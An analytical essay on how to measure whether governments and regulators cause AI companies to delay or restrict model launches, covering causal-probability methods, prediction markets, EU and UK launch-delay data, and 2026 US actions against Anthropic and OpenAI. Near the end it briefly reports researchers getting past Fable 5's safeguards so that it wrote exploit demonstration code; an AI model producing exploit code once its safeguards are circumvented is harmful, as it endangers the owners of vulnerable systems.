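Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, which here is the chance that a request would have delayed a launch that went ahead on time without one. With p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.3, this probability is at least 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. It is relevant to officials who regret not making a request.

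Confounding can badly distort the probability of necessity. If requests never backfire, Tian and Pearl correct for it by adding a second term:

(p1 − p2) / p1 + (p2 − q2) / r

Here r is the share of all launches that had both a request and a delay. In the invented record of a hundred launches, the first term is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, which alone would suggest that two-thirds of the delays after a request would not have happened without it. If officials had never asked, companies would have delayed 60% of the 50 alarming models and 10% of the others, so q2 is 0.35. With r at 0.3, the second term is −0.15/0.3 = −0.5. The corrected probability is about 0.17, so only one in six of those delays would not have happened without the request.

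Getting q2 is the hard part. Unless researchers know it, or can assume that requests are as good as random, even a very long record of requests and delays is compatible with any probability of necessity from 0 to 1. Experiments can supply q2. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a drug. In a randomized trial, 16 per 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 per 1,000 died without it. From the trial alone, the chance that the drug caused a given death seems to be 12.5%. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 per 1,000 users and 28 per 1,000 non-users died. Together, the two datasets imply that the drug caused every death among those who chose to take it, because the terminally ill had all avoided it.

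Governments don't choose at random which launches to object to, so no comparable randomized trial exists for AI releases. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that researchers can narrow the bounds on a probability of causation if they know even part of the causal structure. But all these calculations also assume that companies' willingness to yield to pressure stays the same while the data accumulate. Tian and Pearl thought this assumption was harder to justify in economics than in medicine, and it looks doubtful for developers that have rewritten their release policies within the past year.

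### Influence without a visible demand

A company may change a release because it anticipates how a government would react, which leaves researchers no demand to record. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this "anticipated reactions." Herbert Simon, who worked on measuring political power, recognized that it also makes the order of events misleading, because the company acts first even though the government is influencing it. Dahl's timing condition, which requires the influencing party to act first, would therefore exclude such cases.

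Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, reports that in 1975 Jack Nagel counted it as influence whenever an actor's wishes about an outcome help to cause that outcome. On this definition, a regulator influences a launch if the company would have planned it differently had the regulator wanted something else, even if the regulator never wrote to anyone.

Dür gives the example of European farm policy. The European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies would react to any reform, so the lobbies may have little need to lobby. A researcher who counted their letters and meetings would underestimate their influence. But a lobby that officials ignore may also be quiet because it has given up, so silence alone doesn't show whether a lobby has influence.

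OpenAI may have anticipated the government's reaction to GPT-5.6. Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in mid-June. Officials had also been able to preview the model's abilities. During those weeks, OpenAI could have changed its plans in response to a worried remark at a meeting. A study that began at the formal request would count such a change as part of OpenAI's original plan.

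Selection causes a related error, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. Suppose a government privately threatens ten companies with an order, and eight quietly postpone their launches while two refuse and receive the order. Newspapers would report the two conflicts but not the eight threats that worked.

Similarly, the public may know about one request to Anthropic only because it failed. *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release*, a question on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, quotes an official's account that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause its latest models. The attempt failed, "prompting the export control letter". If Anthropic had agreed, outsiders might have seen only a later launch date.

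Counting announced concessions tends to produce the opposite error. Companies are more likely to announce concessions that give up little, and requests they turn down without consequences often stay private. Both sides also have reasons to describe the same event differently. OpenAI said it was starting GPT-5.6 with a limited preview "at their request", meaning the government's (Fortune, 2026). As the wider launch approached, a White House official disputed that the administration had given a "green light", saying OpenAI didn't need permission (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI's wording attributes an unpopular restriction to the government and the official's presents the process as voluntary, but neither shows what OpenAI would have done on its own.

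Dür describes the same kind of gap in research on lobbying. Many studies take their cases from a database of proposals that the European Commission has sent to the Council and Parliament. The database omits any idea that lobbyists blocked earlier, so these studies underestimate lobbyists' influence. Similarly, a list of model launches omits every model or feature that a company decided never to offer.

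### The records that would settle a case

Four kinds of record would answer most of these questions:

- Internal launch plans with dates would reveal what the company intended before anyone pressed it. Companies keep them secret.
- The time and exact wording of each demand would establish whether it came before the company's decision, and whether it asked for a delay, a smaller first group or only a test. Both sides have this information, and the public usually gets parts of it from leaks.
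- Demands that the company refused are necessary for estimating p1, since a list of successes alone makes pressure look irresistible. These tend to become public only when a conflict follows.
- Launches that nobody contested would supply p2, the rate at which the company delays by itself. The launch dates are public, but the dates the company had originally planned are mostly not, so outsiders can't tell which of these launches were late.

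A plan from May 2026 to release GPT-5.6 first to a few partners would be strong evidence that the request changed little, while a plan for a general launch on 26 June would suggest that it had a larger effect. Even these documents would need some interpretation, because companies keep several provisional plans and the company might already have allowed in May for what it expected officials to want.

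The public record on GPT-5.6 is much thinner. An unnamed source told Axios that two White House offices had made the request, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. The Information reported on a memo in which Altman told staff about the limited launch and said he hoped for a wider one a "couple of weeks later". Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the day before the news broke. The demand has no single date because several offices were involved and the review talks went on privately for weeks.

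Disclosure laws cover only some of these documents. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask federal agencies for their records, which can include letters to a company. Agencies may withhold classified material, trade secrets and internal deliberations, and the Act doesn't cover a launch calendar that never left the company. California's law on frontier AI makes large developers publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, but not their planned launch dates. Lobbying registers mainly record companies' attempts to influence governments, so they would be little help in finding out what a government asked of a company.

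In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, a company may have to produce emails and plans that no disclosure law covers. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI made public early emails in which OpenAI's founders argued about money and control. Those emails help explain how the company began, but they were written long before the requests of 2026. Discovery is also limited to documents relevant to the dispute, so a lawsuit about harm to users might not reveal why a company chose a launch date.

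### Reconstructing a decision

Without these records, a researcher can still try to reconstruct one decision from interviews, press reports and available documents. Political scientists call this process-tracing, which means following each step from what an outsider wanted, through the attempt to influence the decision and the response, to the outcome. Dür cites Maria Green Cowles' study of a group of European industrialists and the Single European Act, the 1980s treaty behind the EU's single market. Cowles argued that the group helped get the treaty passed. Her evidence was that the group had access to leading politicians, its ideas reappeared in their decisions and the timing fitted.

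Process-tracing depends on enough of the causal chain having left evidence. If a crucial conversation took place in private, a strict researcher may conclude there was no influence when only the evidence is missing. Interviews fill some gaps, but lobbyists tend to exaggerate their influence, and decision-makers tend to deny being influenced. People also forget events or rearrange them into a neater story. Dür therefore expects the method to usually underestimate influence.

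Process-tracing also has no standard for how much influence counts as a lot. In another study that Dür discusses, an oil industry group prevented a European compensation fund for spills, which it had strongly opposed. The author still judged the group not very influential, because its successes concerned technical matters. Researchers could easily disagree about how influential a government was if it got a two-week delay and a few changes to a model's safeguards.

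Attributed influence is a simpler method, in which researchers ask the people involved, or expert observers, how influential each actor is. The answers can reflect private channels that no document records, but they measure reputation. In European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain about the other's influence. Experts may also repeat common beliefs about who is powerful, or generalize from a few famous cases. When asked about AI companies, most experts would presumably think first of Anthropic's shutdown in June.

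The third method in Dür's survey, preference attainment, compares what each actor wanted with what happened. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz used a version of it on 15 proposed EU laws. They measured how far a national ministry's first and final positions were from what an interest group wanted, and counted the reduction in distance as the group's influence.

Suppose officials want a model restricted for 30 days at launch, the company says it plans no restriction, and they settle on 13 days. The officials appear to have moved the company by 13 days. But if the company had secretly planned a 10-day restriction, they moved it by only 3. The estimate treats the company's first stated position as what it would have done without pressure, and a company that expects to bargain has a reason to misstate its plans.

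Preference attainment can cover many cases and detect influence that nobody saw. But it tends to overestimate influence because it also credits actors who wanted what would have happened anyway, including Dahl's chameleons. A related method, paired comparisons, scores two actors by whose preferences were closer to the outcome, which lowers the scores of actors with extreme aims. A group that demands a permanent ban and wins a month's delay would score badly even if it influenced the company more than anyone else.

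Dür recommends combining methods that err in opposite directions. In one existing procedure, the researcher asks the actors about their own influence, then asks the other main participants, and finally checks both sets of answers against the course of events. The procedure includes no rule for when the three assessments disagree. They probably would disagree in a case like GPT-5.6, where the parties describe the same decision differently.

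### Prices before and after a demand

Prediction markets let people bet on events such as launch dates. A contract that pays a dollar if a model is released by a certain date might cost 60 cents, which implies a probability of about 60%. If the price drops to 40 cents when news of a government request breaks, traders think the news has reduced the chance of an on-time launch by 20 percentage points. Unlike an interview months later, the price records what people expected at the time.

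Traders also look for signs of the company's own plans. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* describes a student who searched the source files of Google's apps for traces of unreleased models and read little-known researchers' social media posts. Trading volume in AI prediction markets was about $20 million in August 2025. In principle, prices just before a demand could therefore be used to estimate the baseline probability.

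There are real prices for GPT-5.6, mostly from Polymarket, a large prediction market. The request became public on 25 June.

| Date of price | Bet | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 June | Public release by 30 June | 93.5% |
| 23 June | Public release by 10 July | 47% |
| 23 June | Public release by 31 July | 94% |
| 1 July | Public release on 9 July exactly | 13% |
| 1 July | No public release before August | 7% |

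The first price comes from *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?*, and its date is uncertain. If the date is right, traders' confidence fell sharply before the request became public. A model released by 30 June is also out by 10 July, so the chance for 10 July should have been at least as high as that first price. But it was only 47% two days before the news, according to Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by July 10, 2026?* (2026), which republishes Polymarket's prices. The order against Anthropic came between those dates and may have made traders expect trouble for OpenAI too. They may also have noticed that June was running out.

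Traders had put the odds of a public release by 10 July at close to even. OpenAI released the model on 9 July, so the request caused no obvious delay relative to that forecast. But if traders had already accounted for government interference, their forecast didn't estimate what OpenAI would have done alone.

31 July is the only deadline with market prices from both before and after the news. Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by July 31, 2026?* (2026) put the chance of a release by then at 94% on 23 June. On 1 July the chance was 93%, since Orrery's *Will GPT-5.6 be released on July 9, 2026?* listed a 7% chance of no release before August. Traders evidently expected a short postponement at most. The prices can't be used to tell whether the request delayed the release by thirteen days or not at all, because in either case the model would be out well before August.

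These markets were also very small. The 10 July contract had attracted a total of $2,300 in bets, and its price fell 8.5 points in one hour. The 9 July contract moved more than 20 points in one hour on 28 June. In markets this small, a single trader can move the price more than a government request can.

The first reaction to news can be misleading even where more money is involved. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with the military. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a market tracking Anthropic's expected value at its stock market launch fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. A researcher who compared only the hours before and after the news would have found a $75 billion loss that had disappeared two days later. Because the market tracked the company's value, it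 can help estimate the financial cost of defying the government, but not whether Anthropic changed a release.

The wording of contracts matters too. *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) describes how one announcement affected two contracts on Kalshi, a US exchange. On 1 September, Anthropic announced that it was releasing Fable 5.1 to the public and restricting Mythos 5.1 to vetted organizations. The contract on any Mythos-class model paid out, but the contract on a public model called Mythos did not. The second contract's year-end price ranged from 13 to 39 cents within an hour, as some traders bought on the headline while others read the details and sold.

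After the June order, Kalshi prices also implied a 57% chance that Anthropic would restore Fable 5 before 1 July and a 75% chance that it would do so before 17 July. Access returned on 1 July. These prices forecast how long the restriction would last once it was in place. They don't measure how much the order changed Anthropic's behavior, though without an order a company would have been unlikely to withdraw a model three days after launching it.

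The Manifold market was directly about cause, with traders betting on whether OpenAI would delay or withdraw a model by the end of 2026 because of US government demands. In mid-June, a handful of play-money bets put the probability at 20%. The market was to resolve based on credible news reports, so traders were predicting what journalists would write about the cause, and journalists have the same incomplete records as everyone else.

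Confounding would remain even in a larger market with clearer contracts. When traders learn that a government has asked for a delay, they also learn that officials have seen something worrying in the model. The price then falls partly because of the request and partly because the company has probably seen the same thing.

### Companies and countries as control groups

A before-and-after comparison with a control group is meant to remove changes that would have occurred anyway. For example, a company's average time from finished model to launch might rise from 30 days to 50 after a government starts pressing it, while the average at companies under no pressure rises from 30 days to 42 over the same period. The estimated effect of the pressure is then 8 of the 20 extra days. This estimate assumes that, without pressure, the first company would have slowed down as much as the others did.

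That assumption can easily fail in an industry with so few companies. The order against Anthropic reportedly made OpenAI's staff worry about their own launches, so OpenAI would be a poor control group for Anthropic. The comparison understates the effect of pressure if rivals also become more cautious, and overstates it if they speed up to win the pressured company's customers.

Researchers have more data when they study companies' power over users. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a platform's power as the largest average change in users' behavior that any of its available actions could cause. It proposes estimating this power from small differences in where the platform displays content, since an item one place higher on a page may get more clicks just because of its position. Because the definition refers to the strongest available action, the measured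 effect of any single action is a lower limit on the platform's power. By the same reasoning, the effect of a polite request would be a lower limit on what a government could achieve.

Legal thresholds might provide a similar comparison for launches. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, so one could compare the launch dates of models just above and just below that threshold. But few frontier models fall near it, and developers can choose which side their models fall on.

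Comparing a model's launch dates across countries avoids some of these difficulties, because the company, the model and its test results are the same everywhere. If the model reaches one country months after another, the model's danger or a delay in finishing it cannot by itself explain the gap. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, has compiled these dates for Europe and the United States. The comparison assumes the company would have launched in both places at once if their rules and officials had been alike. Translation, local demand or a shortage of nearby servers could also delay a launch, so the most useful comparisons are between countries with similar markets and different laws.

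It also assumes that pressure in one country does not affect launches in other countries. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic blocked access for everyone, so comparing American with foreign users would have produced an estimate of zero for the order's effect.

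## Delays in the EU and UK compared with the United States

In June 2026, GovAI published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared launch dates in the EU and the UK with those in the United States, then used public sources to judge why some releases came late or never came. They wanted to help lawmakers weigh a regulation's aims against the risk that companies will keep models out of the regulated market.

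### How often models arrive late

The four companies launched most models in Europe as soon as in the United States. They delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, and Meta's rate was far above the average.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Wait for a model while it ranked first in the world | 71 days, web app only | None |

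The ranking in the last row uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The delayed model was Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released on 4 March 2024. People in the EU could not use it through Anthropic's web app until the middle of May, but European software developers had API access from the first day, so the model itself can't have been the obstacle. A developer that runs a consumer app collects personal data directly from the public and is responsible for it. When the developer sells API access, much of this responsibility passes to the business customer. The difference in access is consistent with a legal explanation but doesn't prove it, because a consumer launch also needs customer support and local payment methods.

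The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases. Since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, they seem to have counted a model twice if it was late in both markets. They tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The remaining three cases are in neither group.

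These figures allow a rough estimate of Dahl's M. With two markets and 375 releases, there were 750 possible European launches. If the 56 launches would have been on time without regulation, then regulation raised the chance of a delay or non-release by 56/750, or about 0.075. Attributing all 68 cases to regulation would raise M only to 0.09. The probability of necessity, which is the chance that a late or missing launch would have been on time without regulation, is much higher, at 56/68 or about 82%.

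This M measures the effect of having Europe's laws and regulators, averaged over eight years and many models that no regulator asked about. The effect of one regulator's objection to one launch could be much larger. The count also gives a week's delay the same weight as a model that never arrives. The researchers call regulation the primary cause of the 56 cases, but not necessarily the only one. For example, if a privacy review held up a launch for two months, but the French version would have taken one month anyway, regulation accounts for only half of the wait.

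Delays became less common over time. Between January and May 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or UK. The researchers suggest that the developers had grown from research groups into businesses, with proper compliance departments and more to gain from selling everywhere. Regulators had also clarified how data-protection law applies to language models, which made launches less risky.

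### What the comparison can and cannot separate

The model is equally dangerous on both sides of the Atlantic, so differences in danger can't explain the delays. The UK shares a language with the United States, so translation can't explain late launches there. It also kept most of the EU's data-protection law after leaving the Union, so the wording of that law can't easily explain why launches were late more often in the EU than in the UK. The researchers attribute this difference to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules in the EU. In Dahl's terms, EU and UK regulators have a similar base of power but use different means. The EU also has 24 official languages and some laws that the UK lacks, so enforcement may not account for the whole gap.

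The launch dates are much better established than the causes of the delays, which the researchers had to infer largely from company statements and press reports. A company that is late for its own reasons may prefer to blame a regulator, especially if it wants the law changed. Apple, which is not among the four companies in the study, illustrates the difficulty. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports Apple's claim that EU regulators rejected every proposal it made for bringing its new Siri to iPhones and iPads. Apple has campaigned against the law at issue, the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors. A regulator could reply that Apple was free to launch if it gave rival assistants the same access to the phone. Both accounts could be accurate, but a researcher who had only Apple's would attribute the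 delay to regulation.

The study only tentatively attributes the delayed and withheld models to European regulation. Its co-author John Lidiard is less cautious in Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, where he says that regulation "led" companies to delay or withhold models.

Comparing launch dates also misses changes that a company makes worldwide or without delaying a launch. For example, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spent months examining how the largest developers handle personal data. Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026) reports that ten of them, including all four in GovAI's study, made or promised changes. They agreed to give people clearer information and better ways to exercise their rights, and to assess their safeguards more strictly. Delays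 may therefore have declined because companies now meet regulators' demands in advance, rather than because regulators have less influence.

Developers face outside pressure in the United States too, which a comparison with US release dates can miss. When OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, Europeans waited no longer than Americans, so the comparison would show no delay. It would also show none for models that companies offer only to selected organizations. The GovAI researchers name GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT-Rosalind as examples. They add that after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, American national security policy may be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation.

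### Three disputes over personal data

According to GovAI's researchers, the main regulatory barrier was data-protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, for using people's personal data. Language models learn from text that mentions millions of people who never dealt with the developer. Regulators can order a company to stop using the data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

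Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used this power at the end of March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' data. It objected that the company had no evident legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had no EU headquarters then, so any national authority could act alone. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately and restored it on 28 April, after publishing more information about its training data, giving all Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data and making Italian users confirm their age.

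Without the order, OpenAI would almost certainly not have withdrawn ChatGPT from Italy for four weeks. It kept the service running in the other EU countries, which had the same law, and nothing suggests it had planned to close it in Italy alone. The order's effects outside Italy are harder to determine. Three days before the service returned there, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Reuters that the setting came from months of work and not from the Italian order. If the order did hasten the setting's release, a comparison between countries would miss that effect.

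Google's chatbot Bard is a better example of a late launch. Google opened it to users in the United States and the UK on 21 March 2023 and to most of the world in May, but left out the EU. In mid-June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Google because its European headquarters are in Dublin, told Politico that Google had informed it of a plan to launch in the EU that week. The regulator had not received a detailed briefing or a written assessment of the privacy risks, and said the launch would not go ahead yet. Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July. By then it had given users more information and more control over their data, and had agreed to report back to the regulator after three months.

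Unusually, Google's intended EU launch date is public, and it implies that the Irish regulator's objection delayed the launch by about a month. The gap between the American and EU launches was 114 days, so attributing all of it to the objection would overstate the effect almost fourfold. Regulation may still have contributed to the first twelve weeks of the gap, if Google expected trouble and spent the time preparing for it. Google may also have spent those weeks on ordinary product work, since the July version could handle about 40 languages.

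Regulators objected to Meta's training plans, and Meta responded by withholding a release. In the spring of 2024, Meta told Europeans that it would train its models on their public posts. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, the Irish regulator asked Meta to wait, and Meta paused the plan on 14 June. Meta said that without local data it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience", and that it therefore couldn't launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe.

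Meta AI launched in the EU in March 2025 as a text-only assistant. Its underlying model had not been trained on EU users' posts, which Meta had called necessary nine months earlier. Meta started that training in late May, after giving people longer notice and a simpler form for objecting. Meta may have lowered its standards as competitors gained European users, or it may have held back the assistant partly to put pressure on the regulators. The request clearly delayed the training, but its effect on the launch date is much less certain than in Google's case.

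Meta had also paused its training plans in the UK at the ICO's request. It resumed them in September 2024 and launched Meta AI there in October, five months before launching it in the EU. The UK and EU had nearly the same law, but the UK regulator settled the question sooner. This fits the GovAI researchers' view that enforcement and slow clarification matter more than the text of the law.

Images, audio and live video seem to have faced higher barriers than text. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its next model that handles both images and text from the EU, calling the regulatory environment unpredictable. When Llama 3.2 came out that September, the licence for its image-reading versions excluded people and companies based in the EU. No regulator had publicly asked for this. OpenAI released Advanced Voice mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, to paying users in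 the EU about four weeks later than in the United States. It announced the European launch in a reply to a user on 22 October 2024, according to TechRadar's *Finally, Europe can use ChatGPT Advanced Voice mode without a VPN*.

### The AI Act before and after August 2026

The GovAI researchers found no strong evidence that any other law, including the EU's AI Act, had caused a delay, but the Act had had little time to cause one. Its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could not fine their developers until 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). GovAI's data cover only the first ten months of those duties, before any enforcement. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could create new barriers, as Figueiredo (2026) noted in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed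 release of frontier AI in Europe*.

On paper, the Commission now has strong powers over releases. Its AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release and restrict access to it.

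Before enforcement of the EU AI Act began, developers did not delay launches to complete the paperwork it required. The Act requires a public summary of the content used to train each general-purpose model. On the day enforcement began, 20 summaries were still missing, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. One was for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public in July. The Commission could not yet fine companies in July, however, so the missing summary is weak evidence of what they will do now that it can.

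No developer appears to have publicly blamed the AI Act for delaying a model between August and early December 2026. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 in ChatGPT on 7 October, and its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe the rollout as global. Most of the delays since August have involved agents, which act on a user's behalf, for example by sending email or buying things. In mid-October, Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) listed three new products that had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU: the revamped Siri, Meta's agent Muse and OpenAI's agents, called Dots.

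OpenAI launched its Dots agents on 29 September, but excluded Pro subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, a model that Pro subscribers could also use in ordinary chats, so a count of model releases, like GovAI's, would miss this delay. Pro is a plan for individuals, and OpenAI's notes mention no such exclusion for the Business Premium plan. Claude 3 Opus had the same split between consumers and businesses two years earlier.

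OpenAI's assistant Dots reached the UK after a 64-day wait. Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026) dates the British launch to 2 December, and the same rollout brought Dots to Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Lupa.cz's *OpenAI konečně v Česku spouští očekávanou novinku* attributes the wait to regulatory requirements on privacy and data handling. HeadTopics' *OpenAI despliega su agente Dots en Europa con capacidad de compra*, a summary of a story in the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*, similarly reports that OpenAI spent the two months making sure it complied with European data-protection rules. The delay in the UK and Switzerland also suggests that data protection was the reason, because the AI Act doesn't apply to launches there but both countries have data-protection laws much like the EU's. This isn't conclusive, since OpenAI might have grouped all of Europe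 together for convenience.

Europeans still did not have every feature after the launch. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) mentions that only Plus subscribers in the United States could use ChatGPT Wallet to authorize an agent's purchases. The cause could be financial regulation, or OpenAI may not yet have built the payment system for other countries.

Regulators can change a product before its release, as they did with Meta's Muse, which launched in the UK on 24 November 2026. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) talked with Meta for several weeks, starting when Meta informed it of the planned launch. Meta then changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers, the CMA (2026) reported on the day of the launch. In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said that it had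 explained Meta's legal duties to the company before the launch, and that Meta had agreed to a voluntary scheme of monitoring and reporting.

Neither regulator said it had asked for a later date, and the talks may have fitted into time that Meta needed anyway. The changed terms are better evidence of influence, since Meta would otherwise have had little reason to rewrite them in consumers' favor just before launching, though only a draft from before the talks could confirm this. Firms now have to expect such talks. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that a week before the launch, the CMA, the ICO and two other regulators wrote to ministers that companies should engage with them early and meet the applicable requirements before bringing a personal agent to the UK. If companies comply, British regulators may affect many launches without objecting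 to any of them.

In November, the European Commission was still collecting information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been recently, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to support stronger steps, up to fines and removing models from the market. If the Commission removes a model, the effect will be as easy to see as that of Italy's action in 2023. Until then, the Act would mostly influence releases by leading developers to act in anticipation of enforcement, for example by running an extra test before a launch.

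### Approval before launch in China

Under Chinese rules in force since 15 August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. A slow regulator therefore delays a release in China but not in the EU, where a developer can usually launch unless a regulator objects.

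Companies appear to have waited for approval before the first launches under these rules. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but for months admitted only invited users and people from a waiting list. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, after receiving approval. SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu opened their chatbots to the public the same day. Rival companies rarely finish their products on the same day, so the approvals almost certainly determined the date. It is unknown how long each company would have waited without the rules. Baidu, for example, might have kept its waiting list through the summer anyway for lack of computing power. The launch dates also can't be compared with those in another country, because these companies built their chatbots mainly for the Chinese market.

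## Orders and requests from the US government

American law, unlike China's, doesn't require developers to get approval before launching a model. But in June 2026 the US government set up a voluntary review of new models, ordered Anthropic to restrict two models it had launched three days earlier, and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers first. Trump had almost signed an earlier version of the review in May.

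### From the dropped draft to the executive order

The review was a response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic shared with a limited group of companies and institutions in April. Anthropic warned that Mythos was too good at finding software security flaws for wider release (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). According to CyberScoop, a draft executive order would have given the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other agencies 90 days to test new models.

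Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, persuaded the White House to drop it. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was Trump's own dislike of regulation. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS.

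In this case technology executives were pressing the government, but we can still ask what would have happened without their pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks phoned Trump on the day of the planned signing. The White House had already arranged for executives to attend, so Trump would probably not have cancelled that day if nobody had objected. But Trump disliked regulation and needed little persuading, and the same call might not have swayed a president who wanted the order. Musk wrote on X that he had talked with Trump only after the decision. If that is true, Dahl's timing condition rules Musk out as a cause of the cancellation.

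The callers didn't represent the whole industry. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models officials were most likely to examine, had both indicated that they favored voluntary vetting.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, lists two notable changes from the May draft: the maximum period of early government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce gained a role in consultations. Some industry officials had wanted a 14-day limit. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm, called the changes a minor win for the industry because the two documents were otherwise practically the same. The lobbying seems to have delayed the order by twelve days and cut up to 60 days from a voluntary review.

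### What the 30 days precede

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can give the government access to models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model before everyone else. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) and Fortune both reported instead that the government would get access up to 30 days before the broader release.

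For example, a developer might give a model to officials on 1 September and to trusted partners on 1 October. The order sets no deadline for public release, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. But the review might cause no delay if the developer shares the model with officials while still finishing its own tests.

The review covers only models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified testing process. The order states that its section on model reviews doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but this doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days later, the government restricted two models through export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive goods and technology.

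The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review. Officials had no finished procedure to follow when they confronted Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected organizations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a government directive to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The suspension covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

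Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls against frontier models.

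Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Defense One (2026) reported that NSA analysts had also lost access to Mythos, though the agency might still have been able to use earlier versions.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic, officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic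 stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders could repeat the comparison with models already on the market.

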